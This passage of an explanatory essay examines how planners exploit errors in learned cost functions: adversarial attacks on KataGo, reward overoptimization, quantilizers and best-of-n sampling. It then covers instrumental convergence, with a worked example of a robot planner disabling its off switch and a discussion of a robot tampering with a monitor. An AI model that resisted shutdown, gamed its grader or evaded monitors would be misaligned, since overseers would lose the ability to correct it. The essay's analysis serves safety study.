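Training on the planner's own states helped in only one of the three tasks. Agrawal and colleagues think the main problem was that the predicted cost changed too erratically as the actions changed, and they conclude that more data alone would not fix it. Worst-case training made the predicted cost smoother.

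A small example shows why smoothness matters. Suppose the true cost of an action *x* is *x*², and the model predicts *x*² + 0.1 sin(50*x*). The prediction is never off by more than 0.1, but the slope of the error can reach 5, while the slope of the true cost is 2*x*. A gradient search that starts at *x* = 4 and takes small steps gets stuck near *x* = 2.45, where the true cost is about 6. A search that compares predicted costs at many separate points does much better, because errors of at most 0.1 can reverse the order of two actions only if their true costs differ by less than 0.2. This may be why the cross-entropy method did better than gradient search on the original model.

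Worst-case training doesn't need a simulator, which makes it practical for real robots. It must be tuned, though, because altering the inputs too much makes planning worse. The results apply only to searches of a particular strength on tasks like those in the training data, so a longer or cleverer search might still find remaining errors.

### KataGo

The Go program KataGo is a good test of how well search can correct errors, because its goal of winning is exact and it looks ahead using the real rules. It can't search to the end of the game, so a neural network estimates the chance of winning from the positions where the search stops. Only this estimate and the network's move suggestions can be wrong.

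In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not the network's weights. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. When the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while the outcome could still change, the opponent lost all of the next 1,000 games.

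They then trained a second opponent, which found a deeper error. It lets KataGo form a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically predicts that it will win with more than 99 percent confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This opponent is a poor player that loses to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo at every level of search in the table, where a visit is roughly one position examined in the search:

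| KataGo's search per move | Opponent's win rate (percent) | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3 | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82 | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72 | 50 |

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring attack from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90 percent of games against a leading KataGo bot.

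KataGo did worst when its network chose moves without search, so search reduced the weakness. This suggests that a planner is harder to exploit than the policy inside it. But KataGo's search corrects the network by using the exact rules of Go to look ahead. A robot that plans with a learned world model has no exact rules, so searching further may add errors instead.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original opponent soon stopped winning. With further training, however, it found variants that worked. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated nine times between training the attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's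 usual type of network, in case the network design was to blame. They then trained new attackers:

| Defence | Attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits (percent) |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, network of May 2024 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42 |
| Transformer network | 78 |

*Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organization FAR.AI, gives results for an earlier network, from December 2023, that had the first defence. The network lost 65 percent of games to a new attacker at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated blunder, in which the network gives away two stones for no reason. An attacker that exploited this blunder won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but did worse against deeper search.

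The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. One new attacker won 81 percent of games against the program from the nine-round defence at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Defending against any one known attack took little computation, but in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training the defence.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself. Rings are rare in such games, and there are so many kinds that training on some of them doesn't teach the network to handle the rest. In August 2026 the developers of KataGo added transformer networks to its main training run. These are stronger than its earlier networks, but Tseng and colleagues' results give no reason to expect the new design alone to remove the weakness.

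A planner's search can exploit errors in its cost function because it looks for whatever that function scores best. This can have some of the same effect as an opponent who has studied the errors, which most robots don't face.

### Two ways for learned costs to generalize badly

Byrnes makes this argument about LeCun's design and identifies two places where a trained network has to score situations unlike its training data. The joy detector, or any other trained detector in the intrinsic cost, has to score whatever the AI later perceives, and the critic has to score plans that nobody has tried.

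Byrnes calls both problems adversarial, "with the adversary being the AI itself". In an example of the first, an AI gets a good score from its joy detector by watching films of happy people. It starts editing its own films and finds that certain odd textures score even higher. It now has a reason to keep playing the film, and to object if people want to switch it off.

In the second case, an AI can invent new technology and considers plans that would change the world in unprecedented ways. If the critic mistakenly gives one strange plan a very low cost, a wide search is likely to find it. Byrnes points out that the plan would look to the AI like a brilliant solution that nobody had thought of.

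The system can recover more easily from an error in the critic than from one in the intrinsic cost. If the critic underrates a plan's cost and the plan goes badly, the memory records the high cost and training corrects the critic. This works for ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't help if the damage is irreversible. LeCun's intrinsic cost never changes, so an error in the joy detector stays. The error also spreads to the critic, which learns to predict the detector's output. After the AI has watched its strange film, the critic will correctly predict that watching it again gives a low intrinsic cost.

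### Turner's argument against maximizing a grade

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the fault lies in the design of any system in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor aims only to get the best score. LeCun's actor and cost module fit this description.

Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. One child cares about doing those things, while the other cares only about choosing plans that the mother would rate highly for them. At first they act alike. As the second child gets cleverer, it notices quirks in her judgment. Perhaps she has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realizing it, gives higher ratings to plans that involve time near the teacher. A superintelligent version of this child might find a string of symbols that she would rate absurdly highly, and it would then have every reason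 to write it on the blackboard. The first child could think of the same trick but would have no reason to use it, since it involves no work.

The argument also applies when the grader is a function inside the AI that scores imagined plans, so the AI doesn't have to tamper with anything physical. Turner reasons that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so some will almost certainly get a very high score by mistake. An actor that searches thoroughly enough will choose one of these. This applies even to a simple goal such as making diamonds, because the grader has to recognize diamonds in every future that a plan could produce. Turner therefore prefers agents that consider a few plans and, like the first child, want the outcome rather than the score.

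Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agrees that this risk is important but doesn't think it rules out the design. He mainly objects that the first child's values also have to be instilled, which can go wrong. A mother who tried to instil a love of hard work might get a child who values difficulty for its own sake, takes harder and harder courses and fails them. People training an AI to want diamonds might accidentally reward it for producing pictures of diamonds. The AI would then use all its intelligence to pursue pictures, even though it has no grader to fool.

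Turner replies that values needn't be perfect, because an agent with slightly wrong values isn't looking for the cases where they are wrong. Shah doubts that the difference is so clear. An AI that wants diamonds and runs huge factories would look for tiny savings, some of which would add impurities. It would have to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Its search for efficiency would keep pushing it towards the cases where its concept of a diamond is least reliable.

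Shah also argues that a grader's mistakes are acceptable as long as the actor can't exploit them. Considering only two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because the process that generates them can favour bad ones. Another critic in the same discussion notes that people consider few plans and still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society would have many more chances to do the same.

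The experiments support part of each position. The attacks on KataGo show that an evaluator can be far better than any human on average and still have errors that a modest search can find. They also show that fixing known errors doesn't remove the rest. But Agrawal and colleagues made a model much harder for its planner to exploit, so the amount of exploitation depends on the grader and the search. Turner's conclusion is most convincing for a very capable planner with a wide choice of actions, and much less convincing for a robot arm that chooses among short movements like those in its training data.

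### What the remedies cost

Besides selecting less aggressively, designers can keep the search near familiar situations by penalizing states or actions unlike those in the training data. Suppose a familiar plan has a predicted cost of 10 and an unusual one a predicted cost of 4. A penalty of 8 for unfamiliarity raises the unusual plan's score to 12, so the optimizer chooses the familiar one. This protects the system if the prediction of 4 was wrong, but gives up the better plan if it was right. V-JEPA 2-AC's limit of about 13 centimetres per movement is a strict version of this idea, because the planner could not use a longer movement even where one would have worked.

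A large penalty would also remove much of the reason for planning. LeCun wants systems that can handle situations nobody anticipated, and the penalty discourages those situations.

Uncertainty-aware planning is meant to be more selective. The system trains several models and adds to a plan's average predicted cost a penalty that grows with their disagreement, so it can still choose an unusual plan if the models agree about it. If three models predict costs of 4, 10 and 16 for one plan, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is about 4.9. With a weight of 1 on the standard deviation, the plan scores 14.9, and the system prefers a plan that all three models put at 11.

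But models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If all three wrongly predict a cost of 4, the disagreement penalty is zero, and a search that minimizes this total will favour such plans. The measure of uncertainty is another learned score that the search can exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber say that uncertainty estimates help somewhat but don't fully solve the problem. Caution also interferes with the task. In the block-pulling test of Seo and colleagues' safety filter, penalizing disagreement reduced failures but left more attempts unfinished.

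Training on worst-case inputs can reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 image classifiers trained this way with ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the most robust classifier labelled 93.6 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary one. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3 percent of its range, the robust classifier's accuracy fell to 75.3 percent. On average, the robust classifiers in this test were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design.

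Worst-case training improved the performance of Agrawal and colleagues' planner on every simulated task, so the trade-off isn't universal. The original model's errors were already causing failures, so making the model more robust also made the planner more capable. Bunzel's classifiers already worked well on ordinary images before they were defended, so they had more accuracy to lose. Defending them reduced that accuracy, and the best of them still mislabelled a quarter of the images under attack, although the attacker could make only tiny changes. A planner that is free to choose any sequence of actions can move much further from its training data than those changes allow.

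## Is sampling from low energies safer than minimizing energy?

The other remedy is to select less aggressively. A system can draw its output at random, with low-energy outputs more likely than others, instead of searching for the output with the lowest energy. How much this helps depends on what the system draws from and how strongly the energy influences the draw.

### Temperature

Let *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) be the base distribution, the probability that the system would produce *y* without any selection. This could be the distribution of a language model's ordinary random output or, for a robot, of human operators' movements. The system draws each output with a probability proportional to *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*)e<sup>−β*E*(*y*)</sup>. Dai and Du note that any energy-based model can take this form. The inverse temperature β sets the optimization pressure. At β = 0 the system follows the base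 distribution, and as β grows the system comes closer to purely minimizing energy.

Suppose the base gives ordinary outputs 89.9 percent of the time, good ones 10 percent and harmful ones 0.1 percent. The energy function scores ordinary outputs at 1 and good ones at 0, but wrongly scores harmful ones at −10. At β = 0.5, the three weights are 0.899 × 0.607 = 0.545, 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and 0.001 × 148.4 = 0.148. Dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities, here in percent:

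| β | Ordinary | Good | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 86.2 | 12.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 68.7 | 12.6 | 18.7 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 98.1 |
| Pure minimization | 0 | 0 | 100 |

No value of β produces good outputs more than 13.2 percent of the time. The formula weights outputs by the size of their scores, and the scoring error on harmful outputs is much larger than the real difference between good and ordinary ones. Any β large enough to favor good outputs therefore favors harmful ones far more.

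### Langevin sampling and path-integral control

When outputs vary continuously, a system can draw from this distribution by adding noise to gradient descent, a method called Langevin sampling. At each step, the system moves *y* a small distance down the slope of β*E*(*y*) − ln *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*), then adds random noise to it. With small enough steps and enough time, the values of *y* it visits approximately follow the distribution.

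In the earlier square-root example, where the energy is (*y*² − 4)², gradient descent from 1 always ends at 2. Langevin sampling eventually reaches −2 too, but must first cross the hill at 0, where the energy is 16. With a flat base, the time this takes grows roughly in proportion to e<sup>16β</sup>, which is about 55 at β = 0.25 and almost 9 million at β = 1. A short run therefore samples mostly from the valley where it started. It may miss a harmful output in another valley, but a longer run would find it, so the protection comes from the short run rather than the temperature.

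Model predictive path-integral control (MPPI) applies the same weights to plans. The controller draws many action sequences around its current plan, simulates each one and gives it a weight of e<sup>−β × cost</sup>. Its new plan is the weighted average of these sequences. At β = 0 this is a plain average, while a very large β gives almost all the weight to the lowest-cost sequence.

Suppose the controller draws 899 ordinary plans, 100 good ones and 1 harmful one, with the costs from the example. At β = 0.5, the harmful plan gets 19 percent of the weight. Because the controller averages the plans, it moves every action about a fifth of the way towards the harmful plan, rather than carrying that plan out one time in five. Averaging can also create a danger that none of the plans has on its own, as in the earlier example of routes around a child.

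The cross-entropy method, which keeps a fixed share of the lowest-energy plans, has a different weakness. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) showed in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* that it does not optimize the average result when evaluations are noisy. Suppose half the plans always have an energy of 1, while the other half have an energy of 0 one time in five and 10 otherwise. If the method keeps the best tenth, it keeps only plans from the second half that happened to get 0, even though plans in that half have an average energy of 8.

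### Quantilizers

A quantilizer uses the energy only to rank outputs. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, and MIRI described it in *New paper* (2015). The designer chooses a fraction *q*, such as a tenth. The quantilizer keeps the lowest-energy outputs that together make up that fraction of the base distribution, and draws one of them at random, in proportion to its base probability.

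In the example, the best tenth is made up of all the harmful outputs (0.1 percent of the base) and good outputs (9.9 percent). The quantilizer therefore picks a harmful output 1 percent of the time. The risk would still be 1 percent if the energy function scored harmful outputs at −1,000 instead of −10.

Taylor's bound covers any harm that the energy function misses, provided the hidden cost *c*(*y*) is never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the proof, which takes three steps:

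1. The quantilizer gives each output it keeps a probability of *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*)/*q*, or less if the output lies on the boundary and only part of it fits. Every other output gets zero. So no output's probability exceeds *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*)/*q*.
2. The expected hidden cost is the sum of each output's probability times *c*(*y*). Since *c*(*y*) is never negative, this is at most the sum of *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*)*c*(*y*)/*q*.
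3. That sum is the base's own expected hidden cost divided by *q*.

With *q* = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times the base's, and with *q* = 0.01 at most a hundred times. The example reaches the tenfold limit because every harmful output is in the best tenth.

Taylor also proved that no other rule offers a better guarantee from the same information. If a rule makes some output more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base does, all the hidden cost could lie in that output. Guarding against this requires capping every output at 1/*q* times its base probability. A quantilizer achieves the lowest energy possible under that cap by giving the maximum allowed probability to the best-scoring outputs first.

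Best-of-*n* sampling is easier to build. The system draws *n* outputs from the base and returns the one with the lowest energy. A comment in *explained simply quantilizers* calls it almost as good as a quantilizer. It has a similar bound, because the system can return only outputs it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given output in *n* attempts is at most *n* times its base probability. In the example, the chance of returning a harmful output is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, or 1 percent for *n* = 10, 9.5 percent for 100 and 63 percent for 1,000.

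### KL divergence as a measure of pressure

Researchers usually measure optimization pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base. For each output, they take the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its base probability, then average this over the outputs the system now produces. The result is zero if selection changes nothing. In the example it reaches 6.9, the logarithm of 1,000, when the system always picks the harmful output:

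| Method | Good (percent) | Harmful (percent) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at β = 0.5 | 12.6 | 18.7 | 0.8 |
| Best of 10 | 64.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Quantilizer, best tenth | 99.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Best of 100 | 90.5 | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| Best of 1,000 | 36.8 | 63.2 | 4.6 |
| Sampling at β = 1 | 0.4 | 98.1 | 6.7 |

Sampling at β = 0.5 stays slightly closer to the base than best-of-10, but is almost 19 times as likely to produce harm. The exponential formula achieves the lowest average energy for any given KL, which also makes it the most efficient way to exploit a large scoring error. A small KL is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the energy function has no large errors.

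The formula becomes much safer if designers discard the sizes of the scores. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) convert scores to percentile ranks between 0 and 1 before they apply it in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. With ranks in place of energies, β = 10 would give good outputs 63 percent of the time and harmful ones 1 percent, almost the same rates as best-of-10.

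### The base must be safe

A quantilizer can multiply the base's risk. A 1 percent chance of harm may be acceptable if the harm is a rude remark, but if it is a fatal accident, even a 0.1 percent chance in the base is too high, and any *q* below 1 can raise it. A base copied from human behavior is only as safe as people are in the same job, and only if the copy is accurate.

The bound works well against plans that people would almost never try. A system designed to accept a good enough result might still build a second system that maximizes the score, since that is an effective way to reach such a result. But if the base distribution gives this plan a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 chooses it with a probability of at most one in 100,000.

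The proof also fails if hidden effects can be good as well as bad. Suppose half the base's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half a hidden harm of 100. The base looks harmless because the average is zero, but a quantilizer that keeps only the harmful half does 100 units of damage each time. The post *when to use quantilization* points out that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the base has a guarantee. It also warns against maximizing the score minus a penalty for unusual actions. Such a system still tends to settle on a single action, and nothing limits that action's hidden harm.

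Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. One score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations beat the agents trained to maximize the score on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of the same demonstrations, they did substantially better only on the hopping-robot task, with *q* = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two.

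### Overoptimization in language models

In the example, the share of good outputs from best-of-*n* rises with *n* until it peaks at 95 percent at *n* = 44. Beyond that, harmful outputs displace good ones, even though the average energy keeps falling. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then selected answers by the proxy's score and checked the gold score.

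The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-*n*, it followed *d*(*a* − *bd*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. By this formula, the score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to the base's level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, then found that it held up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the decline.

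Gao and colleagues also optimized the proxy by reinforcement learning, which moved much further from the base model in KL to get similar results. They concluded that KL can't be used to compare different methods. Adding a KL penalty to the reward had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score, since selecting for noise, as in the optimizer's curse, would only slow the improvement. They attribute the fall mostly to answers that are too unlike the proxy's training data.

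Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons.

### Recent work on best-of-*n*

Two opposing effects explain the peak. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the shortfall from a good comparison policy is at most about *C*/*n* + ε√*n*, leaving out constants and logarithms, where ε is the reward model's typical error on the base's outputs. The first term shrinks as *n* grows because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer, and *C* is large when the base rarely produces one. The second term grows because a larger sample is also more likely to include an answer that the reward model overrates. The best *n* grows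 only as ε<sup>−2/3</sup>, so a reward model with an eighth of the error justifies only four times as many samples.

Huang and colleagues' alternative weights each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, so the weight grows linearly with the score rather than exponentially. In the example, one setting of this rule gives 89 percent good outputs and 11 percent harmful ones, which is far better than the exponential formula but riskier than the quantilizer. They proved that with the setting fixed, more samples can't push performance below a guaranteed level.

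Khalaf and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as *n* grows. A designer who can measure true quality on a trial set can therefore look for the peak and stop there. In one of their tests, the proxy misjudged only the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers. From about *n* = 50, sampling from the *n* answers at a well-chosen temperature gave about 10 percent more true reward than always taking the one the proxy scored highest.

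The damage can be large on ordinary tasks. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a language model with 3 billion parameters answer questions and a reward model choose the best of up to 512 answers. They then added a "caution" penalty for unusual answers. To measure how unusual an answer is, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers, and used its prediction error. The table gives accuracy in percent:

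| Test | Reward model, best *n* | Reward model, *n* = 512 | With caution, *n* = 512 | Caution alone, *n* = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On the two harder tests, picking the most typical answer worked better than using the reward model, with or without caution. The penalty network had trained only on GSM8K, so its success on the other tests is encouraging. But a reward model that does worse than typicality alone is a poor one, so these figures probably overstate the problem for systems with better reward models.

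The conclusion about best-of-*n* also depends on how researchers define success. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judged methods by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer beats another. They prove that some alternatives that looked better in earlier theory are suboptimal by this measure. Best-of-*n* is still open to reward hacking, but they give a variant that provably eliminates it.

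### Heavy-tailed errors

The energy function's worst errors matter less if large errors quickly become rare as their size grows. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, extreme values are so rare that they hardly matter. In a heavy-tailed one, their probability falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy while being no more useful than the base policy.

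Suppose the chance that the base produces an output with a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³. A policy that raises the chance of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds more than 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the base of about 0.15. If the policy instead raises the chance of rewards above a million to one in 100,000, the average still rises by more than 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. The other 99,999 outputs in every 100,000 are like the base's, so the average quality may not improve at all.

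Under these conditions, the weights in the exponential formula add up to infinity for any β above zero, however small, so no probability distribution fits the formula. A real reward model has a highest possible score, which keeps the sum finite, but the system may still put most of its probability on the few outputs that reach that score.

A quantilizer's bound on harm still holds, because the bound doesn't depend on the size of the scores, but the quantilizer may stop being useful. Kwa and colleagues also showed that if errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, outputs above a very high threshold are no better on average than outputs from the base distribution. A quantilizer with a tiny *q* would then be selecting almost entirely for error.

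If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes true quality grow without limit. Both the light tails and the independence matter. For example, suppose quality follows a bell curve and the reward model misjudges only mediocre outputs. The highest scores then go to overrated mediocre outputs, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

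Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. Using the best result 1 percent of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. A stronger search might find worse errors. Light tails also don't prevent overoptimization, since Gao and colleagues observed it anyway. Kwa and colleagues suggest that in practice errors and quality are not independent.

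### Long tasks, repeated draws and commercial demand

A small risk per decision adds up. In the example, the base's 0.1 percent risk becomes 9.5 percent over 100 independent decisions, while the quantilizer's 1 percent becomes 63 percent. The bound is weakest for harms that require a series of unusual steps. If a harm takes five such steps, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that chooses each step separately could be up to 100,000 times as likely as the base to cause it.

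A quantilizer that ranks whole plans instead could make the same harm at most ten times as likely as it is under the base, but it gives up much of the benefit. If a step drawn from the base is good one time in ten, the best tenth of ten-step plans typically contain only about three good steps, while choosing each step separately would make nearly all ten good. MIRI's announcement reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

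Repeated selection also removes the protection that soft optimization gives. If a second system takes the best tenth of the quantilizer's outputs, the share of harmful ones rises from 1 to 10 percent, and a third round raises it to 100 percent. The cross-entropy method selects repeatedly. Users add a round of selection when they generate ten answers and keep their favorite, which has the same effect if their judgment shares the energy function's blind spot. Developers add one when they train the next model on selected outputs, because those outputs become the new base distribution. Collecting fresh human feedback between rounds helps if people can recognize the harmful outputs.

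Companies also have a commercial reason to select harder. In the example, the average energy improves from 0.25 at *n* = 10 to −0.95 at 100 and −6.3 at 1,000, so a company that watches only the energy would keep raising *n*. A company that measured the share of good outputs would stop at *n* = 44, where the risk of harm is 4.3 percent, or 43 times the base's. To keep the risk below 0.5 percent, it would have to stop at *n* = 5, where only 41 percent of outputs are good. A competitor without that limit could deliver good outputs more than twice as often.

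## Would a planner with fixed objectives resist correction?

If a flaw in the objective gets past every other safeguard, people can still switch the system off or change what it optimizes. Whether a planner would resist depends partly on how its current objective scores futures in which people do this.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some means are useful for so many different goals that most capable agents will pursue them. The usual examples are staying in operation, keeping the same goals and gaining resources. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

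### An off switch in the world model

Suppose a robot needs ten minutes to fetch coffee. Its cost is 1 for every minute without coffee, and it plans 60 minutes ahead. Its world model predicts a 5 percent chance that someone will switch it off at the start, in which case the coffee never arrives and the cost is 60. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected cost is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 60 = 12.5. Disabling the switch takes one minute and guarantees the coffee, for a cost of 11. The planner therefore disables the switch, although its objective has no term for survival.

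Small changes to the example reverse this choice:

| Version | Cost of leaving the switch | Cost of disabling it | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.5 | 11 | Disable |
| Plans only 20 minutes ahead | 10.5 | 11 | Leave |
| World model omits the switch | 10 | 11 | Leave |
| Penalty of 5 for disabling | 12.5 | 16 | Leave |
| Same penalty, 20 percent chance of shutdown | 20 | 16 | Disable |

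The robot also needs an action that affects the switch. Most model predictive controllers don't meet several of these conditions. For example, a controller that plans a car's path a few seconds ahead, using a model of tyres and steering, can't represent a person who might turn the controller off.

LeCun's design is meant to have a broad world model and many possible actions. Its critic could also extend a short planning horizon by estimating the costs beyond it. If the robot plans 20 minutes ahead but the critic adds 40 for the later minutes without coffee, the cost of leaving the switch alone is 12.5 again. But the robot records nothing while it is off, so it isn't clear what its critic would learn about being off.

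The penalty works only if it is large enough and covers the right actions. If locking the door takes two minutes and also keeps people from the switch, that plan has an objective value of 12 and avoids the penalty. A hard constraint against disabling the switch would also allow the planner to lock the door.

### The 2019 debate

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an essay in *Scientific American* arguing that people overestimate the risk of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun thinks a machine would have such a drive only if someone built it in. The essay started an argument on Facebook, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

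Russell answered with a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The optimal plan includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no hatred or survival instinct. Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its switch instead. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is also something to avoid.

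LeCun argued that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. This is true in the example, because after the delivery the cost is zero whether the robot is on or off. The argument doesn't hold for objectives without an end, such as keeping a battery charged or a factory running.

He also said that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguard terms, and compared this to building cars without brakes. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks, Russell took it as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. LeCun thought the episode unremarkable, because the company had noticed the side effects and changed the objective. The example supports both of them, but Facebook's ranking system could not plan to prevent the change.

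As further protection, LeCun suggested a second AI built only to stop the first. He said the second AI would always win if both had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones. Bengio took Russell to be worried that such a machine would have weapons and could have a badly chosen objective of its own. Bengio thought the two sides might really disagree about how much risk is acceptable, with LeCun and Zador content with a 99.9 percent chance of getting the objectives right.

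LeCun also pointed out that the AI systems of the time were not autonomous. Developers trained them on an objective in advance, and the systems then carried out tasks "with no regards to the objective". That was a fair defence of those systems, but the design he published three years later uses its objective while it runs. Russell's argument therefore applies more directly to that design than to the systems LeCun was defending.

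### Hunger, pain and curiosity

Byrnes applies the argument to three drives that LeCun suggests for the intrinsic cost. A robot with a hunger term has a reason to make sure it can recharge, by charming people into helping or by finding a charger it can use without permission. A robot with a pain term has a reason to limit what people can do if it predicts that they might damage it. A robot with a curiosity term has a reason to gain enough control that people can't keep it from finding new things to explore.

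These drives favor control over the robot's circumstances, but they don't all favor staying switched on. A robot that is off feels no pain, so a planner with only a pain term might switch itself off. A curiosity term would favor staying on, because a robot that is off discovers nothing. The result depends on how the cost module scores the off state, which LeCun doesn't mention in his passages on the intrinsic cost. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states the full requirement: the agent should shut down safely when told to, neither block nor cause its own shutdown, and otherwise do its job well.

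Designers could leave these three terms out, but Byrnes responds that the system may need curiosity to learn at all, and that useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create similar incentives. One could also reply that people feel hunger and pain, yet make good colleagues if others treat them well. But Byrnes points out that most people also care about kindness and fairness for their own sake. A sociopath feels hunger and pain without that concern for others, and may cooperate only until betrayal is more advantageous.

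So the design needs prosocial terms, and Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write them. The joy detector described earlier was an attempt to make LeCun's brief suggestion concrete, and it failed. Human kindness shows that some mechanism for it exists, but that mechanism might depend on growing up in a human body among other people. Byrnes wants researchers to solve this problem before they build the rest of the architecture, because otherwise they may first learn how to make a capable, selfish AI.

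Roman Leventov proposed a partial remedy in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*. He would add a module, the "Altruism Controller", to record how much prosocial and self-interested terms usually contribute to each kind of plan. Practical concerns such as saving power normally decide how a robot opens a cabinet, while the happiness of the people around it should weigh more in its plan for a day. If self-interested terms influenced the day's plan unusually strongly, the module would make the system reconsider at a higher level or reconfigure the part that proposes plans.

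This monitor makes good use of an explicit objective, because the system can compute each term's contribution separately. But it needs prosocial terms that work. If the joy detector gives a harmful plan a high score, the controller will classify the plan as unusually altruistic and raise no alarm. Leventov admits that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it. He also suggests training parts of the critic to judge whether plans meet human standards in fields such as ethics and science. Byrnes replied that even if only one person's opinion counted, it would be unclear what code to write.

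LeCun again argues for solving such problems through iteration, and in the 2019 debate he gave the example of early jetliners that lost their wings. But unlike an aircraft, a planner might hide a fault if it predicts that people would respond by switching it off. Bengio worried in the same debate that more powerful systems would leave people less time to respond and less warning.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

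In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked how many objectives would have the same effect as the one in Russell's coffee robot example, which LeCun can dismiss as a single foolish objective. Alex Turner, the first author, later argued against agents that maximize a grade.

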